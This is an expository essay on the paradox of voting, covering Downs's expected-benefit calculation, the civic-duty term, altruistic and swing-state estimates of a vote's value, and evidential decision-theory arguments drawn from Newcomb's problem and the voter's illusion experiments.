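# The paradox of voting: why rational people vote when one vote almost never decides an election

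## Downs's argument, and the answer that people vote from duty

The paradox of voting is a problem in political science, economics and philosophy about why people vote in large elections. One vote among hundreds of thousands almost never changes the result, and voting takes time and effort. Someone who weighs that effort against the chance of changing the result should, it seems, stay at home. Yet millions of people vote, many in countries where the law doesn't require it. Some writers call this the paradox of not voting, which helps distinguish it from an older puzzle with a similar name, the Marquis de Condorcet's discovery that one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A.

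The paradox raises two separate questions, why people vote and whether it is rational for them to. Confusion might explain why someone votes without justifying it, and there might be an excellent reason to vote that hardly any voters have in mind. The main answers appeal to duty, to the good of everyone the result affects, to what a person's own vote reveals about how similar people will vote, and to the idea that each voter is choosing as one of many people who reason alike. The appeal to duty came early, as a repair to Downs's theory, which had made the problem famous.

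### The calculation

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy*, the economist Anthony Downs (1957) set out to describe how governments and citizens would behave if they all pursued their goals efficiently. He used "rational" to describe people's means, not their ends, so a monk who empties his mind of logical thought in order to contemplate God is acting rationally if doing so helps. Downs narrowed the definition for politics. He assumed that elections exist to select a government, and he counted behaviour at elections as rational only when it serves that purpose. A man who prefers party A but votes for party B to prevent his wife's tantrums may be doing what is best for his own life, but he is irrational in the model because he is using his vote for a domestic end.

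Geys (2006), in *'Rational' Theories of Voter Turnout*, sets out the argument in the form that most later writers use. A citizen prefers one of two candidates, and B is the benefit to her if her side wins. Her vote can change the result only if it is decisive, meaning that it makes or breaks a tie. If p is the chance of that, her expected benefit from voting is p multiplied by B, or pB. The cost of voting, C, includes the journey, the queue, the reading beforehand, and whatever else she could have done with the time, such as paid work, a shift at a soup kitchen or a video game (*The Ethics and Rationality of Voting*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025). She should vote only if pB is greater than C.

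Some numbers show how lopsided the comparison is. Suppose that a million other people vote, that each citizen stands to gain $500 if the better candidate wins, and that voting costs $10. The value of p depends on the size of the electorate and on how close the race looks, and estimating it is a subject of its own; take it to be 1 in 500,000. If the other million votes split evenly, a coin toss will settle the election unless she turns up. Her side therefore has an even chance already, and her vote raises that to a certainty, so a decisive vote is worth half of $500 to her. A selfish voter's expected benefit is

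½ × 1/500,000 × $500 = $0.0005,

or a twentieth of a cent. The cost is 20,000 times as large. (The usual formula leaves out the half, or folds it into p, and nothing important turns on this.) For her to break even, the stake would have to be $10 million, or the chance of a decisive vote 1 in 25. Making voting easier hardly helps. Ten seconds of her time, at $15 an hour, costs about four cents, and that is still some eighty times what she can expect to gain.

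Downs's model explains differences in turnout better than the level of turnout, and its predicted level is nowhere near the number of people who actually vote. Turnout tends to fall as voting gets harder and to rise when more is at stake, as the model predicts, and Geys finds broad support for both predictions.

### Why universal abstention is no answer

The argument can't simply recommend that everyone stay at home, because if everyone did, a single citizen who went to the polls would decide the election. Her vote would raise her preferred candidate's chance of winning from one half to certainty. That is worth $250 to her and voting costs her $10, so she should vote. Anyone else who reasons as she does should vote too, but once they all do, each vote is again worth almost nothing.

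The value of p depends on how many others vote, and they face the same choice. With these figures, turnout settles where a vote has a 1 in 25 chance of being decisive. If each voter is equally likely to back either candidate, that happens when about 400 people vote. That is more than zero, but no real national election has a turnout as low as 400 out of more than a million citizens.

In the 1980s the economist John Ledyard and, separately, Thomas Palfrey and Howard Rosenthal studied this interaction as a game among voters. Some of their models had equilibria with substantial turnout, meaning that many people voted and nobody could gain by changing only their own choice. Geys points out that this result requires each voter to know the others' costs and preferences. Without that knowledge, people in a large electorate abstain if voting is a net cost to them.

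Downs's own answer was that a citizen might vote to keep democracy alive, since it cannot survive if nobody votes. But the survival of democracy is another large benefit that one vote is very unlikely to secure. Wikisum's *Downs*, a set of graduate students' notes, makes this objection. Suppose our voter values democracy's survival at $100,000. Her vote saves it only if turnout without her would be exactly one vote too low for democracy to survive. Even if the chance of that were as high as 1 in 500,000, the expected benefit would be 20 cents.

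The political scientist Elizabeth Sanders (1980), in *On the Costs, Utilities and Simple Joys of Voting*, noted that this benefit avoids the discount only if one voter is enough to save democracy. She added drily that this was not so far-fetched, because a health board election in Texas had recently drawn only two voters. They tied, and a coin toss decided the winner.

### Riker and Ordeshook add duty

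William Riker and Peter Ordeshook, two American political scientists, proposed the best-known repair in 1968. They thought it absurd that a theory built to explain political behaviour should end by declaring the most basic political act irrational. Their formula is

R = pB − C + D,

where R is the net reward of voting and D is the value of the act of voting itself. People usually gloss D as "civic duty", but it covers more than that. The summary in Wikisum's *Riker and Ordeshook* lists a sense of civic duty, satisfaction from voting, and the wish to affirm one's partisanship or one's power to have an effect.

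p does not multiply D, because a voter receives D by voting, whoever wins and by whatever margin. This differs from Downs's version, in which the voter was investing in a distant result. The selfish voter in the example goes to the polls if D is worth at least $10 to her, minus the twentieth of a cent she expects to gain from influencing the election.

Riker and Ordeshook tested the formula on national surveys from the presidential elections of 1952, 1956 and 1960. They sorted respondents by whether they cared about the outcome (B), whether they expected a close race (p), and whether they scored high, medium or low on a scale of citizen duty (D). They compared turnout between groups that differed in only one of these, and did not include costs. Sanders repeated the test with 1,734 respondents to the 1972 survey, adding an index of costs based on rural residence, education, income and time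 lived in the community. The table gives the number of comparisons that matched the formula's prediction.

| What varied | Riker and Ordeshook, 1952–1960 | Sanders, 1972 | Average difference in turnout, 1972 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring who wins (B) | 18 of 18 | 34 of 36 | 11.8 points |
| Sense of duty (D) | 28 of 30 | 15 of 18 | 12.4 points |
| Cost of voting (C) | not tested | 30 of 36 | 9.4 points |
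| Expecting a close race (p) | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 1.7 points |

People who feel a duty to vote are clearly more likely to do so. In the earlier surveys, duty made a larger average difference to turnout than caring about the outcome did. But the measures are rough. The 1972 survey dropped the duty scale, so Sanders had to use agreement with the statement that a person who doesn't care how an election turns out shouldn't vote. Her cost index relies on education and income, which could affect turnout in other ways. Turnout is also self-reported.

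The top row of the table is hard to reconcile with the formula. With a realistic p, the size of B should have no visible effect on whether anyone votes. Doubling our voter's stake from $500 to $1,000 adds only a twentieth of a cent to her expected benefit. Yet among people with the same sense of duty, those who care who wins are noticeably more likely to vote than those who don't. Either voters greatly overestimate p, or caring about the result leads them to vote for some reason other than the chance of changing it.

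According to the theory of expressive voting, people vote to cheer for one candidate or boo another, as fans do at a match. In 1974, John Ferejohn and Morris Fiorina proposed another explanation that leaves out p, the probability that one vote decides the election. A voter who follows the rule of "minimax regret" picks the act whose worst possible regret is smallest. Such a person votes because they would regret missing a chance to decide the election more than wasting $10.

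### Do people vote because they think they might decide the result?

Surveys can measure whether people expect a close race, but that is a poor measure of whether they expect their own vote to decide it. Duffy and Tavits (2008), in *Beliefs and Voting Decisions*, studied that second belief directly in a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh. Each session had 20 students in two teams of ten. In each of 20 rounds, a student could buy a token for 18 cents. The team that bought more tokens won, and every member received a dollar, even those who had bought nothing. The experimenters announced before each round which team would win a tie, so a decisive token was worth the full dollar. A selfish player should therefore buy whenever she thinks her chance of being decisive is above 18 percent. Nobody mentioned voting or elections, which limited the influence of civic duty as far as possible.

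In four of the seven sessions, the students also estimated their chance of being decisive before each choice, and earned up to ten cents a round for accuracy. Their estimates averaged 33 percent, but they were actually decisive about 15 percent of the time. The gap narrowed with experience, though it rarely closed.

Students' beliefs did affect whether they bought a token. Other things equal, Duffy and Tavits estimated a 15 percent chance of buying for a student who thought she could not be decisive, and 34 percent for one who was certain she would be. But the students' choices barely reflected the 18 percent cut-off. Only 52 percent of those who put their chance at or above it bought a token, and 40 percent of those below it bought one anyway. The theory also predicts that the team that would win a tie should buy slightly fewer tokens than the other team, but it bought more. The students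 still earned about as much as they would have if everyone had played the theoretical equilibrium.

Duffy and Tavits suggest that people may vote because they overestimate how much their votes count, which would solve the paradox. This explanation is plausible for small groups but harder to extend to a national election. The students overrated their chances roughly twofold, whereas the voter in the example would have to overrate hers 20,000-fold before the $10 looked worth spending. Duffy and Tavits see no reason why their findings would not apply to larger electorates, though they admit that this is hard to test.

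Field experiments have tested whether people in real elections are more likely to vote when they expect a close race, with mixed results. *One in a Million* (2020) reports two of them. During the 2010 elections for state governors, researchers asked American voters how close they thought the race was, showed them polls indicating either a close race or a comfortable win, and asked again. People adjusted their estimates towards the polls, although they overestimated the chance of a very close result. Their updated beliefs were unrelated to whether they voted. A much larger randomised trial during the 2014 elections also found little relationship between what the polls indicated and turnout.

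Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024) found the effect stated in their title, *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*. They object that some earlier experiments compared a message about closeness with a message on another theme, so any difference might come from the theme rather than from beliefs about the race.

Even if Biggers and colleagues are right that telling people a race is close raises turnout, this would not show that voters are making Downs's calculation. If a message convinced our voter that her chance of being decisive was 1 in 5,000, a hundred times better than before, her expected benefit would rise to five cents. By that calculation, she should still stay at home. People who respond to closeness must either be greatly overestimating p or be responding to something else about a close race, such as the excitement or a feeling that one ought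 to vote in such a race. Researchers often find higher turnout in close races, but this may also be because parties campaign harder where they might lose.

### Is duty an explanation, or a name for the problem?

If p contributes so little, D has to account for nearly all of the reason to vote. Critics object that any act can be made to look rational by adding a large enough private satisfaction to its benefits. The explanation is also circular, since the evidence that people get something out of voting is that they vote. Geys concludes that a theory which can explain any action after the fact in this way loses its predictive value. In 1957 Downs had already warned against calling all behaviour rational on the ground that it aims at something and must have seemed worthwhile, and he confined his citizens to political goals to avoid doing so. By his standard, the warm feeling of having voted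 is a non-political goal, like the husband's quiet evening at home.

Ordeshook (2006), looking back on *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, answered the charge of tautology by comparing voting to eating at a restaurant. A hungry person who goes to a restaurant is satisfying a private need. Nobody expects her to be there to reduce world hunger, and nobody calls it a tautology to explain her visit by her appetite. He asked why people make this charge when the same kind of explanation is applied to voting.

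This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only public purposes can explain a public act, but it is a weaker defence of D. Hunger explains eating because we can find out who is hungry without waiting to see who eats, for example by asking when they last had a meal. D can explain voting in the same way only if someone measures it separately from turnout. Riker and Ordeshook did this with their duty scale, and people who scored high on it did vote more, so the theory is not circular. But the scale only ranks people by their sense of duty and doesn't measure how much that duty is worth to them. As Wikisum notes of later criticism, the surveys show that a stronger sense of duty makes voting more likely, which is a weaker claim than that the net benefit of voting is positive for those who vote and negative for those who don't.

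Some voters also seem to be trying to affect the result, since supporters of a small party often desert it for a larger one that has a chance of winning. A voter who weighs only her duty against the trouble of voting has no reason to switch, because she has done her duty whichever box she marks. Cheering doesn't explain the switch either, since people can cheer for a side that is going to lose.

Whether people *should* vote is a separate question. Someone who feels the duty strongly has a reason to vote in the same sense that a hungry person has a reason to eat, because she will be uncomfortable otherwise. But a sense of duty, unlike hunger, normally comes with a belief that there is something to be said for voting apart from one's own discomfort, and she can ask whether that belief is true. Her neighbour, who feels no such duty, loses almost exactly $10 by voting, and the formula gives him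 no reason to feel differently.

The obvious reply to him, that elections turn out better when people like him take part, is a claim about consequences. If his own $500 is the only benefit that counts, the expected benefit of his vote is therefore still p times $500, or a twentieth of a cent. The psychologist Paul Meehl thought this fatal to every model of the selfish voter. The calculation so far leaves out the other citizens in the example, who also have $500 each at stake.

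## Voting for the good of everyone affected

If the better candidate would bring each of a million citizens $500, that candidate's victory is worth $500 million to them all together. A voter who cares about the total, and gives her own share no special weight, gets a very different answer from the selfish voter's twentieth of a cent. With the same 1 in 500,000 chance of being decisive, the expected benefit of her vote is

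½ × 1/500,000 × $500,000,000 = $500,

which is fifty times the $10 it costs her. The philosopher Derek Parfit sketched this defence of voting in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The $500 has to be an average after subtracting losses, since a policy that helps farmers and hurts city dwellers by the same amount adds nothing to the total. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, reaches $500 for an American presidential election by supposing that one candidate would spend federal revenue, about $10,000 a year per citizen, 5 percent more efficiently than the other.

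The argument holds as the electorate grows. If the number of voters doubles, p falls by about half, but twice as many people stand to gain, so the product stays about the same. *Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) illustrates this with a more modest stake of $10 per citizen. If a third of the population votes and each candidate expects between 47 and 53 percent of the vote, a single vote is worth $250 to the public, whether the country is large or small. Someone who cares a tenth as much about a stranger's gain as about her own should still vote if it costs her less than $25.

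All this depends on p, the probability that one vote decides the election, shrinking no faster than 1/N, where N is the number of voters. Published estimates of p differ by thousands of orders of magnitude.

### Why the estimates differ so much

The simplest model treats every other vote as the toss of a fair coin. The chance that a million tosses split evenly is about 1 in 1,250. This chance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of votes, so quadrupling the electorate only halves it. On this model, our voter's expected benefit to the public is $200,000. But the model also implies that nearly every large election is extremely close. With a million votes, each side would get between 49.9 and 50.1 percent about 95 times in 100.

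If the coin instead lands for the favourite 50.5 percent of the time, she can expect 505,000 of the million votes, and her total will rarely differ from that by more than a thousand or so. The chance of a tie drops to about 1 in 6.5 million billion billion. The philosopher Jason Brennan used the same model in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), with the 122 million voters of the 2004 presidential election, and got a chance of less than 1 in 10^2659. Even if the favourite's victory were worth $33 billion, a vote for her would be worth practically nothing. But Barnett points out that if Brennan's coin is set to exactly 50 percent, the value of a vote rises to more than a million dollars.

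A half-point change in the coin's bias can't really matter as much as the model implies. The model treats the bias as known, when all anyone has is a poll that could be several points out. In Brennan's example, the underdog trails by a single point, yet under the model her chance of winning is about that of a one-in-a-million event happening 442 times in a row. Ord (2023) notes in *Casting the Decisive Vote* that control of the upper house in Victoria, Australia, came down to a single vote in 1985, in an election with nearly 2.5 million voters.

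If our voter admits that she doesn't know the bias, p is again on the order of 1/N. Suppose she thinks the favourite could get anything from 40 to 60 percent, with every total in that range equally likely. With a million voters, about 200,000 totals fall in that range and one of them is a tie, so p is about 1 in 200,000. With two million voters, there are about 400,000 totals, so p is half as large.

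The computer scientist Gary Drescher, in *Good and Real* (2006), claimed that in a large enough election even an altruist can't justify voting by the chance of breaking a tie, because that chance falls faster than the number of voters rises. Jameson Quinn, who works on voting methods, replied that this is true if each voter's chance of backing a given candidate is fixed at anything other than exactly one half. If that chance is uncertain and could be close to one half, the probability of a tie falls only in proportion to the number of voters. Drescher would still be right if the percentage margins of large elections were more predictable than those of small ones. Edlin and colleagues say that closeness in percentage terms doesn't depend much on an election's size, and they note that more than 500 congressional elections in a century had margins below 1,000 votes.

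### Two lower bounds

Barnett and Ord each found a way to set a lower bound on p without choosing a detailed model. Both start from u, the underdog's chance of winning, which we take to be 20 percent in our voter's election.

Barnett makes two assumptions. One is that when a favourite fails to win a majority, she comes within ten percentage points of her opponent at least half the time. That is cautious: favourites lost twelve United States Senate races between 2010 and 2018, and eleven of them came that close. So there is at least a 10 percent chance that the favourite gets between 45 and 50 percent of the vote. With a million voters that range contains 50,000 possible totals. The other assumption is that an exact tie is at least as likely as any particular total below it, because it is nearer to what the polls predict. The tie must then get at least an equal share of the 10 percent, which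 is 1 in 500,000. In general,

p ≥ (u/2) ÷ (N/20) = 10u/N.

Ord assumes only that the probabilities of the possible vote shares form a single peak. At least one side of the 50 percent mark then doesn't contain the peak, and on that side the probabilities rise, or at least never fall, towards the centre. That side represents a win for one of the candidates, so its total probability is at least u. It contains N/2 possible totals. The centre is lowest if the probability is spread evenly over them, which gives

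p ≥ u ÷ (N/2) = 2u/N.

For our voter this is 1 in 2.5 million. Barnett's bound is five times as high because he assigns half of the underdog's chance of winning to a tenth of the range.

| Assumption about the other million voters | Chance of a decisive vote | Expected benefit to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1 in 1,250 | $200,000 |
| Coin known to favour one side by 50.5% | 1 in 6.5 × 10^24 | Less than a trillionth of a cent |
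| Any share from 40 to 60% equally likely | 1 in 200,000 | $1,250 |
| Barnett's bound, underdog at 20% | At least 1 in 500,000 | At least $500 |
| Ord's bound, underdog at 20% | At least 1 in 2.5 million | At least $100 |

Both bounds could fail if the voter expected a landslide but didn't know which side would win, because a tie would then be less likely than a large win for either side. Barnett imagines a voter who sees two polls, one giving a candidate 55 percent and the other 45, and knows that one is fraudulent but not which. Voters rarely have this kind of information before an election.

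One vote can change the result even if, as people often object, courts and recounts settle very close elections, because it can decide whether there is a recount or who wins it. Suppose that legal disputes leave the winner uncertain whenever the result is within 500 votes of a tie, and that a side's chance of winning rises steadily across those thousand or so margins. One vote is then about a thousand times as likely to affect that chance but shifts it by only about a thousandth, so the overall probability that the vote changes the winner is about the same as it would be without recounts.

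Others feel that nobody should act on a chance of one in millions. In reply, Parfit imagined engineers who ignore such chances when they design nuclear reactors. If many components each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe on any given day, a catastrophe will soon happen. Decision theorists have other reasons to be wary of acting on very small probabilities, but a rule of simply ignoring them would allow such catastrophes.

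### Swing states and safe states

A week before the 2008 presidential election, Gelman, Silver and Edlin estimated p, the chance that one vote would decide it (*What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, 2009). They multiplied the chance that a state's electoral votes would be needed for victory by the chance that the state's vote would be tied if they were needed. The result was 1 in 60 million for the average American voter and about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado.

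In *The value of a vote in the 2024 presidential election*, Neyman (2024) used Nate Silver's forecasting model to estimate how much one vote would change a candidate's chance of winning. At the end of August, an extra 68,000 votes for Kamala Harris in Pennsylvania would raise her chance by about two percentage points, or about 1 in 3.4 million per vote. The figure was 1 in 6 million for a typical swing-state vote and about 1 in 28 million for the average American vote. A week before election day, when the race was still close, Neyman recalculated the Pennsylvania figure as about 1 in 1 million.

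These averages cover chances that vary enormously between states. According to *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, an article by 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, Gelman's modelling gives a Californian about a 1 in 100 trillion chance of casting the decisive vote. Nobody can take that number literally, but the chance is tiny because California is very unlikely to tie, and if it did, the Republicans would almost certainly have won so many other states that its result wouldn't matter. With $500 at stake for each of some 330 million Americans, a vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive is worth $8,250 to the public, while a Californian's is worth less than a tenth of a cent.

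The bounds don't help the Californian, because they shrink along with the underdog's chances. Gelman (2024), discussing Ord's argument in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive*, says that 1/N is not a lower bound for a state like California. Ord agrees that safe seats limit the moral case for voting, in Britain and Australia as well as the United States. Even if a two-stage election gives people reasonable odds of casting a decisive vote on average, a minority in marginal places may hold most of the influence.

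### Knowing which side is better

A vote for the worse side does as much harm as a vote for the better side does good. In *It's EA to say voting is EA even though it isn't EA*, Brennan (2020) argues that people who judge acts by their consequences should almost never vote, and that they probably can't tell which party is better anyway. "EA" stands for effective altruism, the project of doing as much good as possible with one's time and money.

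*Voting is like donating thousands of dollars to charity*, an essay about the 2012 election, accounts for this uncertainty by multiplying the benefit by the chance that the voter is right minus the chance that she is wrong. If our voter is 55 percent sure of her choice, the expected benefit of her vote falls from $500 to $50. She breaks even at 51 percent using Barnett's bound and at 55 percent using Ord's, so her judgment needs to be only slightly better than guessing for voting to be worthwhile. If she is less than 50 percent likely to be right, her vote does harm on average.

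A voter might doubt that she has even a small advantage in judging which candidate is better. In a close election, about half the voters disagree with her, and many of them have thought about it too. 80,000 Hours replies that many voters aren't trying to work out what is best for everyone, and that many know little about politics. Before the 2014 election, only 38 percent of Americans knew that the Republicans controlled the House of Representatives. But other voters' failings give her an advantage only if she is better informed and fairer-minded than they are, and feeling sure is poor evidence that she is. In a tied election, exactly half the votes are for the worse candidate, however confident those voters are. Barnett avoids this difficulty by asking what a well-informed citizen should do, which is a legitimate question but leaves each voter to decide whether the answer applies to her.

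### Better uses of the time

Becoming well informed also takes time. Econlib's *Freiman how is voting like the SAT* discusses the philosopher Christopher Freiman's comparison of voting to the SAT, an American college entrance exam that lasts a few hours but takes years of preparation to do well on. If our voter needed 40 hours of reading to choose sensibly, at $15 an hour, the reading alone would cost $600, which is more than the $500. People who follow politics for pleasure don't face this extra cost. 80,000 Hours suggests that others could ask a better-informed friend who shares their values.

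A harder problem is that the $10 measures only what our voter's time is worth to *her*. If everyone's benefit counts when she votes, it should also count when she does something else. In *A Quick Argument Against Voting*, Freiman argues that most people should move the time they spend on politics to more effective private altruism. Suppose that a dollar given to an excellent charity does as much good as $100 given to her fellow citizens, the ratio 80,000 Hours uses for illustration. If she worked instead of voting and gave away the $10, she would do $1,000 worth of good, twice the value of her vote. A swing-state voter whose ballot is worth $8,250 would have to give $82.50 to do as much good, which is more than most people earn in the time it takes to vote.

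In the discussion below Ord's essay, Vasco Grilo used much higher ratios and concluded that people who would otherwise work on the most pressing problems, or earn money to give to them, should skip voting if it takes more than about ten minutes. Ord was wary of treating one dollar as equal to $30,000 spread across the American public, because if even a thousandth of the larger sum reached something extremely valuable, it could outweigh the targeted dollar. The objection also applies only to people who would spend the hour that way, so voting is still the better use of the time for someone who would otherwise watch television.

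### Do people vote for this reason?

Edlin and colleagues think that concern for others helps explain turnout as well as justify it. It would explain the survey finding that people who care who wins are more likely to vote, because doubling the stake adds $500 to the expected benefit once concern for others is counted. It also fits the higher turnout in American national elections than in local ones. If people voted because they overestimated small chances, they should, if anything, prefer to vote in local elections, where one vote is more likely to decide the result.

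The theory also predicts *how* people vote. The selfish part of the benefit is negligible in a large election, so even a mostly selfish person who votes to affect the result should choose the candidate she thinks is better for the country. Surveys find that voters' choices follow their views about the country more closely than their views about their own finances. But that doesn't show why they turned out, since someone who votes from duty could choose the same way.

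Other evidence fits this explanation less well. If people were weighing p against the public benefit, expecting a close race should make a large difference to turnout, but in Sanders's data it made very little. Gelman himself doesn't think people vote out of economic rationality. Before the 2024 election he expected 15 to 20 million Californians to vote, although their votes had almost no chance of affecting who became president. Some of them no doubt cared more about the local contests on the same ballot, but local elections draw far fewer voters when held on their own.

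## Treating one's own vote as a sign of how others will vote

A Californian's vote does almost nothing to change who becomes president, but it may still be evidence of how others will vote. Whatever led her to vote, perhaps anger at the government or a liking for one candidate, is probably motivating similar people in Pennsylvania too. If she votes, she can expect more of them to vote than if she stays at home. Philosophers disagree about whether such evidence is a reason to act, and their usual test case is Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choosing between two boxes or just one.

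### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, a player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing. She can take the opaque box alone or take both. A being has already predicted her choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She has watched hundreds of people play, and the being has been right every time.

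Causal decision theory judges an act by what it would cause. The player's choice can't change whether the million is already in the box. If it is there, taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it isn't, she gets $1,000 instead of nothing. Taking both boxes leaves her $1,000 better off in either case, so that is what she should do.

Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good an outcome one should expect, given that one does them. Suppose the being's predictions are right 99 percent of the time. If she takes only the opaque box, she has a 99 percent chance of finding the million, for an expected $990,000. If she takes both boxes, that chance is 1 percent, and she can expect $11,000, including the guaranteed $1,000. Under this theory, she should therefore take only the opaque box.

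The two theories agree about most decisions, because an act that is a sign of a good outcome usually also helps to cause it. When they disagree, evidential theorists often ask causal theorists, "Why ain'cha rich?", since people who take one box get a million dollars and people who take two get a thousand. Causal theorists reply that the people who took two boxes could never have got the million, and that they took the most money available to them.

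### From two boxes to an election

In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis pointed out that another person can take the place of the predictor. Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and each can inform on the other. Informing earns a prisoner $1,000, and each of them also gets $1 million if *the other one* keeps quiet. (The usual version of this "prisoner's dilemma" has jail terms instead of money.) Causal decision theory tells both to inform, since neither can affect what the other does. But if they tend to think alike, a prisoner who keeps quiet has good evidence that the other is keeping quiet too. *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action*, a manuscript by the philosopher Fuller, works out how alike they must be. With a chance c that they make the same choice, silence has the higher expected value on the evidential view when

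1,000,000c > 1,000c + 1,001,000(1 − c),

which is true whenever c is above 50.05 percent.

A voter is in a similar position, except that many more people face the same choice. Staying at home is certain to save her $10, while most of what she hopes for depends on other people. She can't influence them, but they may well decide as she does.

For the selfish voter in the earlier example, victory is worth $500. On the evidential view, she should compare her candidate's chance of winning given that she votes with the chance given that she abstains. Voting is worth her $10 only if the difference is at least two percentage points. Her own ballot adds one ten-thousandth of a percentage point, so the rest would have to come from the evidence her decision gives about what other people will do.

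Each extra vote for her side is worth a twentieth of a cent to her, so to reach the same threshold, her own vote would have to signal about 20,000 net extra votes (extra votes for her side minus any for the other). If her side has 500,000 supporters, that is a rise of four percentage points in their turnout. This assumes that each extra vote adds equally to her candidate's chances, which is reasonable if she thinks a wide range of results about equally likely, but badly wrong if she knows that her side is 100,000 votes behind.

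### The voter's illusion

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, tested whether people choose acts that are signs of good outcomes without causing them. In their first experiment, 38 undergraduates each held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water, exercised, and then held it in the water again. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, the cover story was that the study was about two types of heart, one of which brings more illness and an earlier death. Half of the students were told that people with the healthier type tolerate cold better after exercise, and half were told the opposite.

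Students tolerated cold water for more or less time depending on which they had heard was a sign of a healthy heart, though keeping an arm in cold water can't change anyone's heart. According to the Stanford University News Service, most of them also denied making any conscious effort. A later study, *Effort denial in self-deception*, found that women also changed how much pain they endured when their tolerance supposedly predicted the future quality of their skin, while their reports of how hard they had tried shifted in the opposite direction.

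In the second experiment, 315 undergraduates each imagined supporting Party A in a fictional state with two parties. Each party had four million supporters, and another four million people were independents. Some students read that the two parties' supporters would turn out at equal rates, so the independents would decide the election. Others read that the independents were evenly split, so the party with the higher turnout among its supporters would win. A student's own vote had the same causal impact in both versions, but she could take it as a sign of victory only in the second, where high turnout among people like her would win the election.

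Students who read the second version were more likely to say they would vote, and more likely to think that their decision would affect whether other supporters of Party A voted. Quattrone and Tversky called this the voter's illusion.

The two experiments may not have caught people doing the same thing. Enduring cold water is a sign of a good heart only for someone who isn't forcing it. A student who knew she was forcing herself would learn nothing about her heart, so even evidential decision theory gives her no reason to do it. The behaviour makes sense only if she hides the effort from herself. Sloman (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, tested this with a task in which people tracked dots on a screen after hearing that speed was a sign of high or of low intelligence. People deceived themselves only when they received vague feedback about their speed, not when they received exact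 figures. People know whether they have voted, so that vagueness is missing, but a deliberate vote can still be good evidence about other people, because they are deciding deliberately too.

Wikisum also points out a simpler weakness of the voting experiment, which is that people may not do in life what they tick on a questionnaire about an imaginary state. Saying that one would vote takes almost no effort, whereas the paradox depends on voting taking some time and effort. A story in which the party's own supporters decide the election might also appeal to students' loyalty, or to their sense that everyone should do their share, even if they never thought of their vote as a sign of how others would vote. Their stronger belief that they would affect other supporters is evidence against that explanation, but it doesn't rule it out.

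Experiments with real choices give only indirect evidence on whether people treat their own vote as a sign of how others will vote. *What makes voters turn out* reports laboratory elections in which people were more likely to vote the more confident they were that their side would win, and voted at substantial rates even when they expected a landslide in their favour. Someone hoping to decide the election would abstain if they expected a landslide. People who took their own vote as a good sign would show the observed pattern, since voting would make them more confident, but so would people who simply enjoy backing a winner.

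Voters can treat their own vote as a sign of how others will vote without believing that it causes anyone else to vote. In *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), Tversky and the psychologist Eldar Shafir studied people who cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when they didn't know the other player's choice, although many would have defected if they had known it, whichever it was. They interpreted choices in Newcomb's problem in a similar way, and discussed "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence an outcome without believing that they can.

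In *Two Egocentric Sources of the Decision to Vote* (2004), Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger followed up the voting experiment. They separated the voter's illusion from the belief that one's own vote matters in its own right, which might also lead people to vote. They also argued that whether it is an error to reason from one's own vote to other people's depends on the standard of rationality. It is an error under causal decision theory. Under evidential decision theory, a student who thinks her side is more likely to win if she votes has a good reason to vote, and she is wrong only if she misjudges how much more likely it is.

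### The voter in a safe state

Some writers have based an account of voting on the evidential theory. The political scientist Robert Grafstein proposed it in 1991 as a plausible description of why people vote, and the philosopher Arif Ahmed argued briefly in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that voting in a national election can be rational under this theory. Fuller develops the argument at length as a moral one, about what people ought to do if they should judge acts by their consequences.

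He imagines an election between Daisy, who is much the better candidate, and Donald. The voter would miss a couple of hours of work to vote, and she lives in New Jersey, where forecasters give Daisy between 56 and 64 percent of the vote and well over a 99 percent chance of carrying the state. (These were *The Economist*'s figures for Joe Biden in 2020.) Daisy will almost certainly win New Jersey whatever this voter does, so on the causal view she should not bother to vote. But she has much in common with Daisy's supporters in the swing states, where the result is uncertain. If her decision is correlated with enough of theirs, Daisy is more likely to win the presidency given that this voter votes than given that she abstains.

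Fuller doesn't estimate how strong the connection is, but even a very weak one would justify voting for a public-minded voter. As before, a swing-state vote with a 1 in 10 million chance of being decisive is worth $8,250 to the public: $500 for each of some 330 million Americans, halved because a tie would give the better side an even chance anyway, and divided by 10 million. The New Jersey voter's $10 cost is about 0.0012 of that, so the trip would be worthwhile if her voting rather than abstaining raised the number of net votes she should expect for Daisy in such states by 0.0012.

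As evidence that people's votes are correlated, Fuller points out that Americans vote in recognisable groups, by race, sex, education and where they live. He also cites research showing that people who behave in a certain way tend to think that behaviour is more common than other people think it is. Psychologists call this the false consensus effect, and it appears in real elections. *Candidate preferences and expectations of election outcomes* (2012) found that committed supporters of opposing candidates in 2008 and 2010 regularly differed by 20 to 30 percent in how likely they thought each candidate was to win. Wishful thinking or having mostly like-minded friends could produce that gap. But inferring others' behaviour from one's own is partly sound, since Fuller notes that people's guesses about how common a response is tend to become more accurate when they are first asked how they themselves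 would respond.

Still, the fact that people in a group vote alike doesn't show how much one member's decision adds to what she already knows about the others. A college-educated woman from a city can infer a lot about whom similar women support from those traits alone, before she decides whether to vote.

### What can one vote add to the polls?

Critics of the evidential argument can therefore say that polls and past elections make a single vote worthless as evidence. Fuller replies that the swing states remain uncertain in a typical presidential election despite the polling, so a vote can still be evidence of how they will go. He adds that many voters don't know the polls. More information can also strengthen the connection between a voter's choice and other people's, as well as weaken it. For example, a voter might learn that she has backed the winner in every past election, or that other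 people are weighing the same considerations.

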